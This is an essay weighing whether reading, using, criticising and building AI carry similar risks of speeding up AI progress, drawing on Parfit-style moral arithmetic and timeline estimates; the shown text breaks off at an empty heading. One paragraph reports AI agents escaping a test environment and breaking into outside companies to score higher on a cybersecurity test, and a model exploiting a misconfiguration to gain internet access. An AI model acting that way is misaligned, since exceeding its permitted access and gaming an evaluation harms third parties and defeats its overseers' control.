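# Studying AI and developing AI: do they carry the same risk of speeding up AI progress?

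## What do people fear when they worry about speeding up AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that requires thought when people do it, such as writing, programming or scientific research. Some people in and around the field expect AI systems to overtake humans at most such work, and fear that this will happen before anyone knows how to control the systems. Many of them also worry that what they themselves study, publish, buy or build may bring the dangerous systems closer. They call estimates of when AI will reach a given level of ability "timelines", and "shortening timelines" means bringing that date forward.

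### Where AI progress comes from

Almost all of today's strongest AI systems are built with deep learning. Engineers don't write the rules these systems follow. They start with a neural network, a very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers, most of them random at first. They feed it an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and compare its guess with the right answer. Calculus then shows which way to adjust each number so that the guess would have been slightly better. After an enormous number of repetitions, they have a model that can write new text or code. Engineers often add a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training software strengthens whatever led to success.

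Nobody ever has to understand what the numbers have come to represent. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts guesses that many people assume somebody programmed modern AI line by line, and would worry more if they knew this was false.

Better models come from more computing power ("compute", or specialised chips and the electricity to run them), more or better data, and better algorithms (the design of the network and the methods for training it). Money buys the chips and much of the data, and skilled people find the algorithms. An individual can speed up AI progress only through one of these inputs, for instance by sharing a useful method, bringing in revenue or investment, or adding a capable engineer to a team. Grace's suggestions for slowing AI down involve the same inputs, and include moving funding elsewhere, restricting compute,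 persuading researchers to stop and changing what journals publish.

AI itself has recently become one of the inputs to AI progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. This is called recursive self-improvement.

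The frontier is the most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the work that produces them. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Capabilities work extends what the best systems can do. A student who trains a small network by following a textbook uses the same mathematics as a frontier engineer but does not make the best systems more capable.

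### The case for wanting more time

Amodei's list of dangers includes losing control of AI systems, criminals or terrorists using them for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and severe economic disruption. Others fear human extinction. Grace wrote in 2022 that the median machine learning researcher in surveys gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing it. That figure deserves some caution because, according to a commenter under another essay, only 162 people answered the relevant question in the 2022 AI Impacts survey.

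The usual argument for why an earlier date is worse is that safety research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend and to prevent serious harm from them, goes more slowly than capabilities work. (Alignment research is the part of safety research that deals with a system's aims.) A participant in the 2022 discussion under *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* compared AI to an engine. An engineer can try a new design, find that it runs surprisingly well, and keep it, but has to open the engine and fit sensors throughout to learn why it runs well. On this account, capabilities work can progress by trying designs, while safety research needs to understand how they work. If so, faster progress widens the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about them.

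Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability, and they used it for alignment, the risk of serious failure would fall greatly. His argument depends on having models worth studying. A pause made little sense to him in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers would have had little to study.

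Law changes even more slowly. Few legislatures could draft, pass and enforce a technical law in the time between one generation of models and the next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He noted that in four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

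### The case for going faster

Two arguments point the other way, and both have serious defenders.

One is about whether progress is gradual or sudden. The original post in that 2022 discussion starts from the claim that nobody can align a kind of system they have never seen. Capabilities work done now, while compute is scarcer, produces such systems gradually and gives researchers years to examine them. If the world delayed that work until chips were far more plentiful, progress might come suddenly and leave no time to use the new knowledge to make systems safe. The post gives the example of Redwood Research, a safety organisation whose experiments on language models would have been impossible before the rise of deep learning. If that rise had come later and been faster, such researchers would have had less time for their experiments.

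The most telling reply in the thread was that this works only if more capabilities research today makes later progress more gradual. If it doesn't, speeding up AI by some number of years amounts to putting every safety researcher to sleep for that long and waking them with the deadline unchanged. The commenter doubted the premise because he thought the world already had enough hardware for very powerful AI and mainly lacked the algorithms, which capabilities research finds.

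Another participant used made-up numbers to compare two paths. The long path allows ten years of safety work, but the decisive type of AI is visible only in the last two. The short path allows six years, with that type visible throughout. If a year of work before that type is visible is worth a fraction *w* of a year after, the long path yields 2 + 8*w* useful years and the short path yields 6, so the two are equal when *w* is one half. If the earlier work is worth less than that, the short path is better, assuming those really are the options.

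I think this dissent was stronger in 2022 than it is now, though not because anyone refuted it.

Capabilities work was supposed to give safety researchers real systems to study, and as of 2026 they have them. Amodei, who had rejected a pause because researchers lacked such systems, now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

The other argument is that if careful people hold back, careless ones may build the most powerful systems first. The pseudonymous writer 307th made this argument in a 2023 essay, *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, and Amodei has built Anthropic on a version of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes its rivals to match them. He says the method works best from the front, but concedes that "being ahead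 also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy induces others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate.

Grace tested the logic of racing with a small game. Two players each choose whether to build AI, and anyone who builds loses one unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose ten units. If there is no disaster, a lone builder takes ten units from the other player. A lone builder loses one unit on average, because the equal chances of gaining and losing ten cancel out, while the player who held back loses ten either way. If both build, each loses six on average, and if neither builds, nobody loses anything. Each player does best by doing whatever the other does,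 so mutual restraint is stable as long as each expects it of the other. Grace stresses that she invented the numbers. The game shows that a rival's existence is not enough to justify racing, since the best choice also depends on how likely disaster is and what the rival will do, but it does not refute the argument for careful developers.

### The worry reaches the developers

For years, the argument about speeding up AI was mostly among people who wrote about AI risk. In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies took it up in a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One copy of the statement lists 1,171 signatories, while *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives a higher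 number and notes that they included senior executives. The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask for one, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* pointed out. In that article, Leo Gao of OpenAI said the signatories did not slow down themselves because, although going slower would help, "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI endorsed the aim in a company statement, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

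The danger became less hypothetical the same month, when OpenAI revealed an incident involving its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to "harden" against its new abilities.

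In his September essay, Amodei gave the incident and recursive self-improvement as his two reasons for changing course. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Altman said he agreed on the need for pacing, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. Neither man wants to stop AI development. In his November essay, Amodei still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

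OpenAI did pause some of its own training. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company's largest planned training run was still on hold. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," OpenAI wrote in a post quoted in ABC News's *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on October 1 (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). The two pauses were for repairs to the company's own security and together lasted less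 than four weeks, whereas Amodei was asking for a year or two.

### The acts in dispute

307th distinguishes slowdowns that governments enforce, slowdowns that companies agree on, and individual withdrawal, in which a worried person stays out of AI work, publication or use so as not to speed it up. Most of the proposals of 2026 concern governments and companies. They give little guidance to someone deciding whether to take a course or publish a paper. The acts such a person might consider run roughly from the furthest from the frontier to the closest:

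| Act | What it produces | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a textbook | Understanding of known methods | The reader |
| Reproducing a known result | Practical skill and working code | The person who does it, and anyone they share the code with |
| Using a chatbot | Help with a task; often fees or usage data | The user; the company that runs the model |
| Building a product on a model | A new use for AI, and fees for the model | Customers; the model's developer; investors looking for demand |
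| Criticising or testing models | Knowledge of faults and dangers | The developer, and the public if the critic publishes |
| Publishing safety research | Methods for understanding or controlling models | Anyone, including capabilities teams |
| Publishing a frontier advance | A method that improves the best systems | Every developer able to use it |
| Secret frontier work at a company | A similar advance, and often a stronger model | One company at first |

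The order is debatable, especially at the bottom. A participant in the 2022 discussion argued that published capabilities research adds to a pool of knowledge that anyone can use to build AI, and that private research adds much less to it. But secret work goes straight to a company with the compute to use it. Safety research is also hard to rank, because understanding models better can help people build stronger ones. This unintended progress is called a capabilities externality.

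Mowshowitz once attempted his own ranking, which 307th quotes. He ranked working directly on capabilities, and directly funding that work, as the worst. He ranked applications as less bad, though he worried more about the promising ones because they attract investment. He thought ordinary enthusiasm about AI did little harm unless someone broadcast it widely.

The lumping view is that all involvement with AI carries a similar risk of speeding it up, because all of it contributes to the same field. The strict version is that every kind of involvement carries equal risk, and the weak version is only that every kind carries some.

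The separating view holds that kinds of involvement in AI, such as learning how deep learning works and publishing an advance at the frontier, differ so much in their effects that people must assess them separately. The researcher Steven Byrnes, replying to 307th, went further and urged people to judge case by case, asking what a particular job or paper would change. The separating view is compatible with the weak lumping view, because every act may carry some risk while the amounts differ enormously, but it contradicts the strict version.

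## Why would anyone treat reading, publishing, criticising and using AI as the same risk?

People who lump all involvement with AI together start from something true, which is that the field draws on many people who don't think of themselves as building it. A student who finishes a course becomes easier to hire. A subscriber pays fees, a critic finds a fault that the developer then repairs, and an enthusiastic post may catch the eye of an investor. Set out in steps, the lumping view runs like this:

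1. Every kind of involvement passes something useful to the field: money, data, ideas, trained people or attention.
2. The field turns these into progress.
3. Small contributions from many people add up to a large effect.
4. Nobody can tell in advance which contributions will matter.
5. People who want to do something judge its risks leniently.
6. So anyone worried about AI should treat all involvement as carrying a similar risk of speeding it up.

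Attention is the least obvious item in the first premise. Nate Soares, a researcher who has written for years about the danger of AI, praised DeepMind in a post that 307th quotes. He thought the company had deliberately made its results sound less exciting after about 2016, even though this probably weakened its own position somewhat. Leake, head of research at the small safety organisation Orthogonal, suspects ("not sure!") that telling the public how powerful AI is does more harm than good, because some people will be frightened but others will decide to build AI, and one capable enough builder could kill everyone.

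The usual evidence for the second premise is investment. For this reason, Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023) counts promising applications as a risk even when the people building them never work on a model's design. The third premise needs little defence, and early contributions may also compound because later work builds on them.

The history of the field gives the fourth premise some support. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, the interface designer Andy Matuschak (2023) cites reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. He writes that researchers invented it to bring models into line with human preferences, but that it also made much more capable models possible. Some safety researchers dispute how much it sped up AI progress, but few of its inventors' contemporaries could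 have settled that question beforehand.

The fifth premise is that people can deceive themselves about the risk. Mowshowitz warns people who want to help by working in AI that "you are the easiest person to fool", and that by default they end up working mainly on capabilities. Someone with a job offer, a paper to publish or an idea for an app has a motive to believe the risk is negligible.

The first three premises support only the weak lumping view, because they don't address whether the risks are similar. The strict view depends on the last two premises. In its most plausible form, it is a practical rule that it is safer to treat all the acts alike, because nobody can reliably sort harmless acts from harmful ones and the people doing the sorting will favour themselves.

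Ignorance alone does not justify that rule. In a draft called *What We Together Do*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1988) imagines ten miners trapped by rising water, all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine wherever they are. A rescuer can compare the gates by weighting each possible result by its probability. The first two gates each save five miners on average and the third saves nine, so the rescuer should close the third even without knowing where the miners are.

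People deciding what to do about AI often can't predict the effects of their choices, but that doesn't make those effects equally likely. Nobody knows which new training method will change the field, though a method that already improves the best systems is far more likely to do so than a student's notes on a method from ten years ago.

People can also deceive themselves into too much caution. In the discussion under the essay, 307th argued that worried people fear making things worse more than they hope to make them better, and feel responsible for harm they do but not for harm they fail to prevent. They then believe a roundabout story about causing harm but dismiss an equally roundabout one about doing good. A rule against all involvement guards against wishful thinking but not against these errors. It may even weaken restraint, because someone who thinks reading a textbook is as dangerous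 as taking a job at a frontier lab, and has already read one, would see no reason to refuse the job.

### Who holds the strict version?

Few people do, judging by what they have published. The clearest statement of something like this view comes from an opponent, 307th, who describes a growing attitude among people worried about AI that "anything connected to AI could conceivably advance timelines and therefore is inadvisable". 307th's main evidence is Mowshowitz's ranking of acts, but that ranking treats some acts as worse than others, and 307th leaves out its more permissive second half.

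Mowshowitz writes that testing the limits of AI systems, including jailbreaking them (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions), is "generally a good thing". He thinks it helps people understand and perhaps align the systems more than it advances capabilities, especially if they are careful with what they find. He isn't worried about people using AI for art, code, writing or search, and he says that talking about the impressive things it does "seems fine".

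Elsewhere in the same post, he judges buying shares in AI companies by what it would change, so his advice depends on the company. He advises against investing in those that might be short of money, because the investment gives them more funds and more ambition. He makes an exception for Google, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, which in his view had so much cash in 2023 that their share price barely affected what they could spend.

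*Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* (Leake, 2024) comes much closer to treating all AI work as the same risk, though only for ideas. It claims that basically all ideas, insights and research about AI are potentially "exfohazardous", meaning that they may do harm if they spread beyond the people who already have them. Leake thinks that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building any superintelligence at all, and that far more people, with far more resources, are trying to do the easier thing, so a published idea tends to help them more. Leake's test for publishing is whether an idea helps alignment *more than* capabilities, and Leake thinks the answer is almost never yes.

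Leake responds to two arguments that a person's contribution is too small to matter. Some people say that they are only repeating what is already public. Leake answers that publicity comes in degrees, and that if a ship has "85% sailed", nobody should push it to 87%. Others say that their own ideas won't have much impact. Leake answers that the direction of an effect matters, and that once the direction is wrong, how wrong it is doesn't matter a great deal. On this view, the overall chance of disaster depends on many small impacts, so each person should avoid adding one.

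This still differs from the strict version, because Leake says that a small harm is reason enough to keep quiet, not that all ideas do equal harm. Leake also encourages posts that improve people's judgment or persuade capabilities researchers to stop, and in the comments named several kinds of theoretical research that tend to be good to share. Leake told a critic that people should do whatever has the best expected results and that the post was meant to correct their calculations, which means Leake accepts that those calculations matter.

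Moral condemnation of the industry is selective too. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* groups together the people who lead the industry, work in it, fund it, lobby for it and defend it on social media, and calls for the courage to label people evil when they do evil things. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can.) The list is broad, but it doesn't mention students or ordinary users.

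The strict version is therefore mostly a view that people attribute to their opponents. One of 307th's critics called it a straw man to say that worried people discourage the sort of research that won over the AI scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. That complaint is fair about the published arguments, but it doesn't settle how people behave, since a nervous student may well pick up the strict version from a community where nobody has quite asserted it.

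### From "connected" to "similar in size"

A commenter under 307th's essay took the reasoning further. The commenter argued that any participation in the global economy could conceivably be connected to AI, so worried people should quit their jobs, stop using services, learn to live off nature and become hermits. The commenter added that learning to survive on pure sunlight might become an urgent research priority, because the local ecosystem may also have some connection to the economy.

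Even a baker has a real connection to AI progress, through selling bread to chip engineers and paying taxes that support university computer science. If any connection were enough to make two risks similar, baking would carry a similar risk to frontier research. Anyone who condemns the research but excuses the baking has to argue that the baker's effect is far smaller, and the same argument may also excuse the student or the chatbot user.

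Involvement with AI, in the ordinary sense, is a poor guide to how much someone contributes to its progress. This weakens one reply a defender of the lumping view could make, that the baker doesn't count because he or she isn't involved with AI. An electrical engineer who connects a new data centre to the grid may never have trained a model, but she has still done more for the next generation of models than somebody who spends a year of evenings studying a deep learning textbook without sharing what they learn.

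Critics of Leake's post made the same point. One asked whether Charles Babbage and Alan Turing should have kept the work that led to the computer to themselves. The critic also asked about people who build music generators, which won't end the world but do bring money to AI and create demand for chips. Another replied that refusing to accept any capabilities progress would mean allowing no group to discuss AI, so people have to name an amount they will accept. That requires comparing acts by how much they add to capabilities progress, as the separating view recommends.

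None of this refutes the weak version. The hermit's reasoning fails because it requires an enormous sacrifice to remove a minute risk, but that risk may still exist. The remaining question is whether a tiny share in a very large harm matters morally.

### What a tiny share is worth

Philosophers have argued about that for decades, mostly in connection with pollution, voting and buying meat. Much of the debate starts from *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

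The first mistake is to credit each member of a group with an equal share of what the group achieves. Parfit's example is another flooded mine, with a hundred men inside and a lift that four people can raise by standing on a platform. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people on your own. If you go, a fifth person will take your place. With equal shares, joining the four counts as saving twenty-five lives, which is more than ten. But the hundred will survive either way, so joining saves no one extra and leaves the ten to die.

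The lumping view can lead people to make the same error by assigning everyone in AI a share of its dangers. On Parfit's account, what matters is a person's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens if she acts and what would have happened otherwise. An engineer may have a much smaller effect than her share suggests if her employer would have hired someone equally good, or a much larger one if she has a rare idea.

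The other four mistakes are ignoring what a set of acts does together, ignoring small chances, ignoring small effects, and ignoring effects too small to perceive. Parfit later retracted his claim that the first of these is a mistake. He begins his 1988 draft by admitting that "the mistake was mine", and argues that people need to consider only the effects of single acts, if they count those effects properly.

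Parfit's best-known cases show how to count very small effects. In one, a thousand wounded men lie thirsty in a desert, and a thousand helpers each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will share the water equally among the men. One helper's pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he may not notice. But together the men still get a whole pint more, and the helper ought to give it. The reverse case, as the New Statesman retells it, has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer adds to every victim's pain, too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause agony. In his 1988 draft, Parfit replaced the torturers with "Harmless Polluters", drivers in a city like Los Angeles who don't repair the purifiers on their exhausts. Of these cases, the drivers are the most like people who speed up AI, because they have no wish to hurt anyone.

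Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed that people shouldn't ignore imperceptible effects on large numbers, but found Parfit's main arguments for this highly questionable, including his claim that pain can lessen by an amount too small to notice. Speeding up AI mostly avoids that difficulty because it affects a date or a probability, not a sensation, and a date can move by a second without anyone feeling it. Parfit also remarked that his case is less controversial for trivial harms, such as a little wasted time. Adding up trivial harms is a separate problem. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, considers people who do a small but perceptible harm to each of many victims, and part of the debate around such cases is whether this could ever be as seriously wrong as badly harming one person.

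Suppose it is legitimate to add up small losses across people, and that an act brings dangerous AI forward by one second. About eight billion people would each have one second less to prepare, or roughly 250 years between them. Someone might therefore take a single second seriously, although most of those people would not have spent it preparing. An act that brought dangerous AI forward by a day would take away 86,400 times as much time. By Parfit's reasoning, both acts matter, but the second matters far more.

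Parfit's water cart also shows how two identical acts can differ in effect. If the cart is already full, adding another pint only makes a pint overflow, so the helper has no reason to pour it in. Parfit describes cases in which each extra act has the same effect up to some rough point, then less and less, and eventually none. Similarly, the ten-thousandth tutorial on a standard method adds almost nothing to AI progress, unlike the first public account of a new method.

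One more AI subscription almost certainly won't decide whether a company builds another data centre, but the subscriber can still bear some responsibility. Shelly Kagan's 2011 article *Do I Make a Difference?* explains why, using the example of buying chicken. Suppose a shop reorders chickens in batches of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who can't tell which purchase will do it has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so the expected effect is one death, the same as if each purchase killed one bird.

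To apply the same calculation to AI, suppose a company pays for one more large training run each time it gains a million subscribers. A new subscriber who doesn't know the current total has a one in a million chance of triggering a run, so their expected effect is a millionth of a run. An investor who pays for a tenth of a run that nobody else would fund has an expected effect 100,000 times as great. Kagan's reasoning implies that the subscriber's risk shouldn't be rounded down to zero, but not that it is equal to the investor's.

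Julia Nefsky objected, in *Consequentialism and the Problem of Collective Harm*, that some collective harms have no trigger. If you take grains from a heap of sand until only a few are left, there may be no single grain whose removal ends the heap. Some harms may be vague in the same way, with no single act that turns an acceptable outcome into a bad one. She also denied that a calculation of expected effects must count against the act whenever there is a threshold. The result depends on the facts. For example, a shopper who knows that the next order is a long way off has much less reason to worry.

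In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference*, Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. This requires that the result was still in doubt and might have failed to happen because too few people acted that way. On this view, a person can have a reason to avoid contributing to an AI race even when no calculation attributes a loss to the contribution. Nefsky explains why the person has a reason but says less about how strong it is, and nothing in her account suggests that a reader and a frontier researcher contribute equally.

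How far her objection applies here depends on how we define the harm. If the harm is a date, it can move by any amount, so no trigger is needed. If it is something like "a culture of reckless racing", vagueness is a serious problem, and so is calculating one person's part in it.

### Taking part, and "What if everyone did this?"

Some people object to being part of the enterprise at all, largely regardless of the size of their effect. Philosophers call this kind of involvement in wrongdoing "complicity". The appeal of this objection is clearest when an individual makes no difference. In one of Parfit's cases, two men shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Neither man has made the victim worse off, since the other's shot would have been enough, but it would be strange to let both go free.

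Parfit blames each man for what he intended or had reason to expect. If the two agreed beforehand to shoot, each is also to blame for making the other more likely to do so. These grounds for blame come in degrees. An engineer who joins a frontier team knows what the team is for, and by joining may encourage her colleagues to continue. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to help with that work. Soares made a similar distinction in his request to stop advancing capabilities, which 307th quotes. He addressed it to people who push the frontier "directly and purposefully for its own sake", not to those whose alignment research has that side effect.

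Complicity also requires a group for the person to belong to, and "everyone involved in AI" is hard to define. Parfit writes in his notes for an unfinished part of the draft that some people may act in the same way as the others and yet have no effect. We therefore have to ask what each person's act does before deciding who belongs to the group that causes the harm. A textbook reader can't be guilty of belonging to that group while it is still in dispute whether they belong.

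Another familiar test is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. If every worried engineer took a frontier job, reasoning that someone else would take it anyway, their combined effect could be large. The test is good at exposing such excuses, but Parfit objects that "it can be disastrous to ignore what other people will in fact do".

He separates two situations. In the first, holding back requires no sacrifice and can't make matters worse, so a person should hold back if there is any chance that enough others will too. In the second, holding back requires a sacrifice, and it achieves nothing if too few others join in. His example is voting, where each extra voter wastes a morning if too few people turn out to win. Staying out of AI can resemble either situation. Someone who skips an excited post about a new model gives up almost nothing. Giving up a career in safety research is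 a large sacrifice, and the gain depends partly on how many others do the same.

Matuschak went through nearly all of these arguments in 2023 while trying to make a decision of his own. He designs experimental software for reading and learning, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had given him many ideas for new tools. But he thought AI was advancing recklessly fast and didn't want to speed it up. In working notes for the essay, *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, he asked whether even talking in public about what the models could do worsened the problem enough that he was obliged to stop. He wrote that if he could have no part in designing with them, he might more or less be giving up his career.

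Friends in San Francisco told Matuschak to weigh the benefits against the harms. One said, "You're just not that important!", and Matuschak thought that was basically right about his direct effect. But he also considered his indirect effects. Young designers look up to him, and some might turn to AI because he had. He doesn't build finished products himself, so he relies on startups copying his work, but he couldn't expect them to share his scruples. Successful copies would attract venture capital, which he called "an almost pure force of acceleration". The total effect was still small, but large enough that he decided he would need a strong benefit to justify showing a project in public.

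He also tested rules by asking what would happen if everyone obeyed them. His first rule allowed anyone to invent highly beneficial AI tools in a seemingly low-risk area such as reading. He expected that if everyone followed it, people would lose jobs at an unprecedented rate. The opposite rule, against inventing any tool that displaces jobs, would have ruled out the steam engine. A compromise allowed tools as long as retraining, new jobs and public support could keep up with them, but no one could apply it without knowing the future.

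Anyone who applies the test will face his difficulty, because the answer depends on how one describes the act. "Using AI", "designing a reading tool" and "designing a reading tool that startups will copy" can all be true descriptions of the same work. People who lump these activities together always choose the broadest description, which makes the prospect of everyone doing it look most alarming and hides the differences between users.

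Matuschak took self-deception as seriously as defenders of the lumping view do. He noticed that he wanted approval for his projects and feared falling behind, and after weeks of thought he still felt a "nagging hint of motivated reasoning". He therefore committed himself to limits in advance. He would not publish or deploy an AI system unless he thought it likely to bring significant social benefit, and he would not promote other people's systems uncritically. He ruled out any project likely to displace many jobs directly, serve as a weapon or cause disastrous accidents, which meant turning down work on self-driving cars even though they might save lives. He also promised to stop working on AI altogether if he came to believe it was corroding his morals.

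The commitments allowed the reading tool, at least for now and with as little hype as he could manage. He was not very worried about software he might build for only three friends to use. It could run on the same model as a public demonstration, with the same fees per query going to the same company, but nobody would copy it or use it to raise money.

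## How can the effect of one person's act on AI progress be estimated?

We need a common unit to compare the effect of a published method with that of a subscription or a career, and time is the most convenient. We can then choose a level of AI that matters, such as a system that can do an AI researcher's whole job. An act's counterfactual effect on timelines is how much sooner that level arrives because of the act.

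People disagree about how to estimate one person's effect on AI progress mainly because that progress builds on itself. If each advance helps produce the next, a small speedup today might grow into a large one by the time dangerous systems arrive.

### Does a small gain compound?

In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, argued that progress often looks exponential for a while, and that raising an exponential curve even slightly at the start can have large consequences later. Their graph showed two rising curves, one a little above the other, and the higher one reached a "lethal" level of AI much sooner.

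A critic in the comments, apparently the DeepMind safety researcher Rohin Shah, replied that the push in the graph was not small. It brought the catastrophe forward by a third to a half of the time remaining, so it had to contain as much progress as everyone else would make in that time. He asked for equations and supplied one, dC/dt = kC, in which capability *C* grows at a rate proportional to its current level. He argued that thinking about compounding adds nothing in this model. To estimate how much sooner everything happens, it is enough to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain now.

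He is right about the model, and the result doesn't depend on growth being exponential. It holds whenever the speed of progress depends only on how good AI already is, so that dC/dt = f(C), whatever form f takes. The field is like a hiker whose pace at each point on a trail depends only on the ground there. If someone drives her 100 metres up the trail, she arrives earlier by the time she would have taken to walk those 100 metres, and she walks the rest as she would have anyway.

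In symbols, the time from today's level *C₀* to the dangerous level is the integral of 1/f(C) over all the levels between. A gain of size *δ* removes the first stretch of that integral, so

time saved = ∫ dC/f(C), taken from C₀ to C₀ + δ, which is about δ/f(C₀).

The time by which one person's act brings AI progress forward is the size of the gain divided by the field's present speed. If capability doubles every year, the field needs about five days to improve by 1%, so someone who contributes a 1% gain brings every later level of capability forward by about five days. This is true whether the gain comes this year or eight years from now.

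Conjecture's researchers answered with the example of a discovery that attracts $2 billion of extra investment. If this grows by 20% a year, it will be worth far more after ten years. This is true but compatible with the critic's point. If total investment starts at $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year, then after ten years the extra $2 billion has become about $12 billion and the total about $619 billion, so the addition is still 2%. Throughout the decade, the extra money makes investment reach any given total about 40 days early. Timelines depend on this gap in time, which stays the same even as the gap in dollars grows.

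An early gain can save more time than a late one if progress is faster than exponential. One example is dC/dt = kC², where C is capability and doubling it makes progress four times as fast. Economists use equations of this type to study progress that speeds itself up, although capability in this equation becomes infinite at a finite date, which is impossible for a real technology. With *τ* years left before that date, capability is 1/(kτ), so raising it by 1% shortens the remaining time by about 1%. This saves about 36 days if the gain comes ten years before the date, but only about 7 days if it comes two years before.

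Conjecture's intuition therefore has some merit if AI progress accelerates in this way. But the 36 days are only the time the field would have needed to make the gain by itself at that slow early stage, and they should not be multiplied further. If progress is slowing down because good ideas are running out, the same percentage gain saves more time when it comes late than when it comes early.

### What can make the saving larger or smaller

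AI progress depends partly on the supply of chips, investor confidence and the work of rival researchers. Each of these can change the estimated effect of one person's act.

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher whose arguments the Conjecture post criticised, suggested in the comments that making AI look a year more advanced today might bring the whole timeline forward by only half a year. Progress also depends on growing investment, better chips, training new people and building products. Impressive AI can speed these up, but they still take time.

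A figure like that could come from a simple case in which the speed of progress depends entirely on the calendar, because chips and money set it, and will have doubled by the time the dangerous level is near. Someone who contributes a year's worth of progress at today's speed would then save the field about half a year of later work. Christiano gave his half-year as a plausible view, not a measurement. A researcher at AI Impacts, where Grace works, agreed in the thread that it was probably right in direction, but reported some preliminary evidence against it. In data on AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to change the proportional rate of progress afterwards. The dataset was small and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics.

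Christiano, like the commenter who compared a long path to AI with a short one, valued later years more than earlier ones. He judged most of the safety community's work at the time to be less than a tenth as useful as work done close to a catastrophe. If later years were twice as useful, losing a year now and getting half a year back later would break even. He still concluded that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since about the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. An estimate of how much an act speeds up AI progress therefore isn't enough to determine how much harm it does, though the harm is hard to discuss without one.

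Investment, by contrast, makes the effect larger. Suppose a striking demonstration raises the field's research spending by 1% for one year, and progress speeds up in proportion to spending. The field then does an extra 1% of a year's work, which saves nearly four days on top of the direct gain. Both sides of the Conjecture dispute over chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, gave investment a good deal of weight. Christiano thought that earlier publicity for the technique could have changed timelines almost only through investment, and Conjecture's researchers listed investment among its main effects.

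A discovery can save far less time if someone else would soon have made it. Suppose a researcher finds a method that makes AI 1% more capable, and a rival team would have found it a year later. Under exponential growth, the five days she saves are lost after that year, because capability is then the same as it would have been without her. Under the accelerating equation, ten years before the end point, the field also improves 1% faster during that year, which saves 1% of a year, or about 3.6 days. A discovery that nobody else would have made saves 36 days. The researcher's discovery saves more time if the rival team turns to other useful work instead.

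Conjecture's researchers warned against assuming that rivals are always close behind. They wrote that few people worked at the cutting edge of machine learning and that the market put little pressure on them before ChatGPT, so an idea that seemed obvious to one person might not have occurred to others for some time. The two sides also disagreed about the historical question of how long particular methods would otherwise have taken to develop.

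Put together, the estimate looks like this:

net time saved = (direct gain + gain from money and people attracted) × share that others would not have supplied × share that lasts until the dangerous level

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a method saves five days directly and four more through investment. If others would have supplied 80% of that saving anyway, 1.8 days remain. If half of that lasts, the method brings dangerous AI forward by 0.9 days. The discounts for what others would have supplied and for what doesn't last can overlap, so a saving that fades because rivals catch up should be discounted only once.

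### One more researcher

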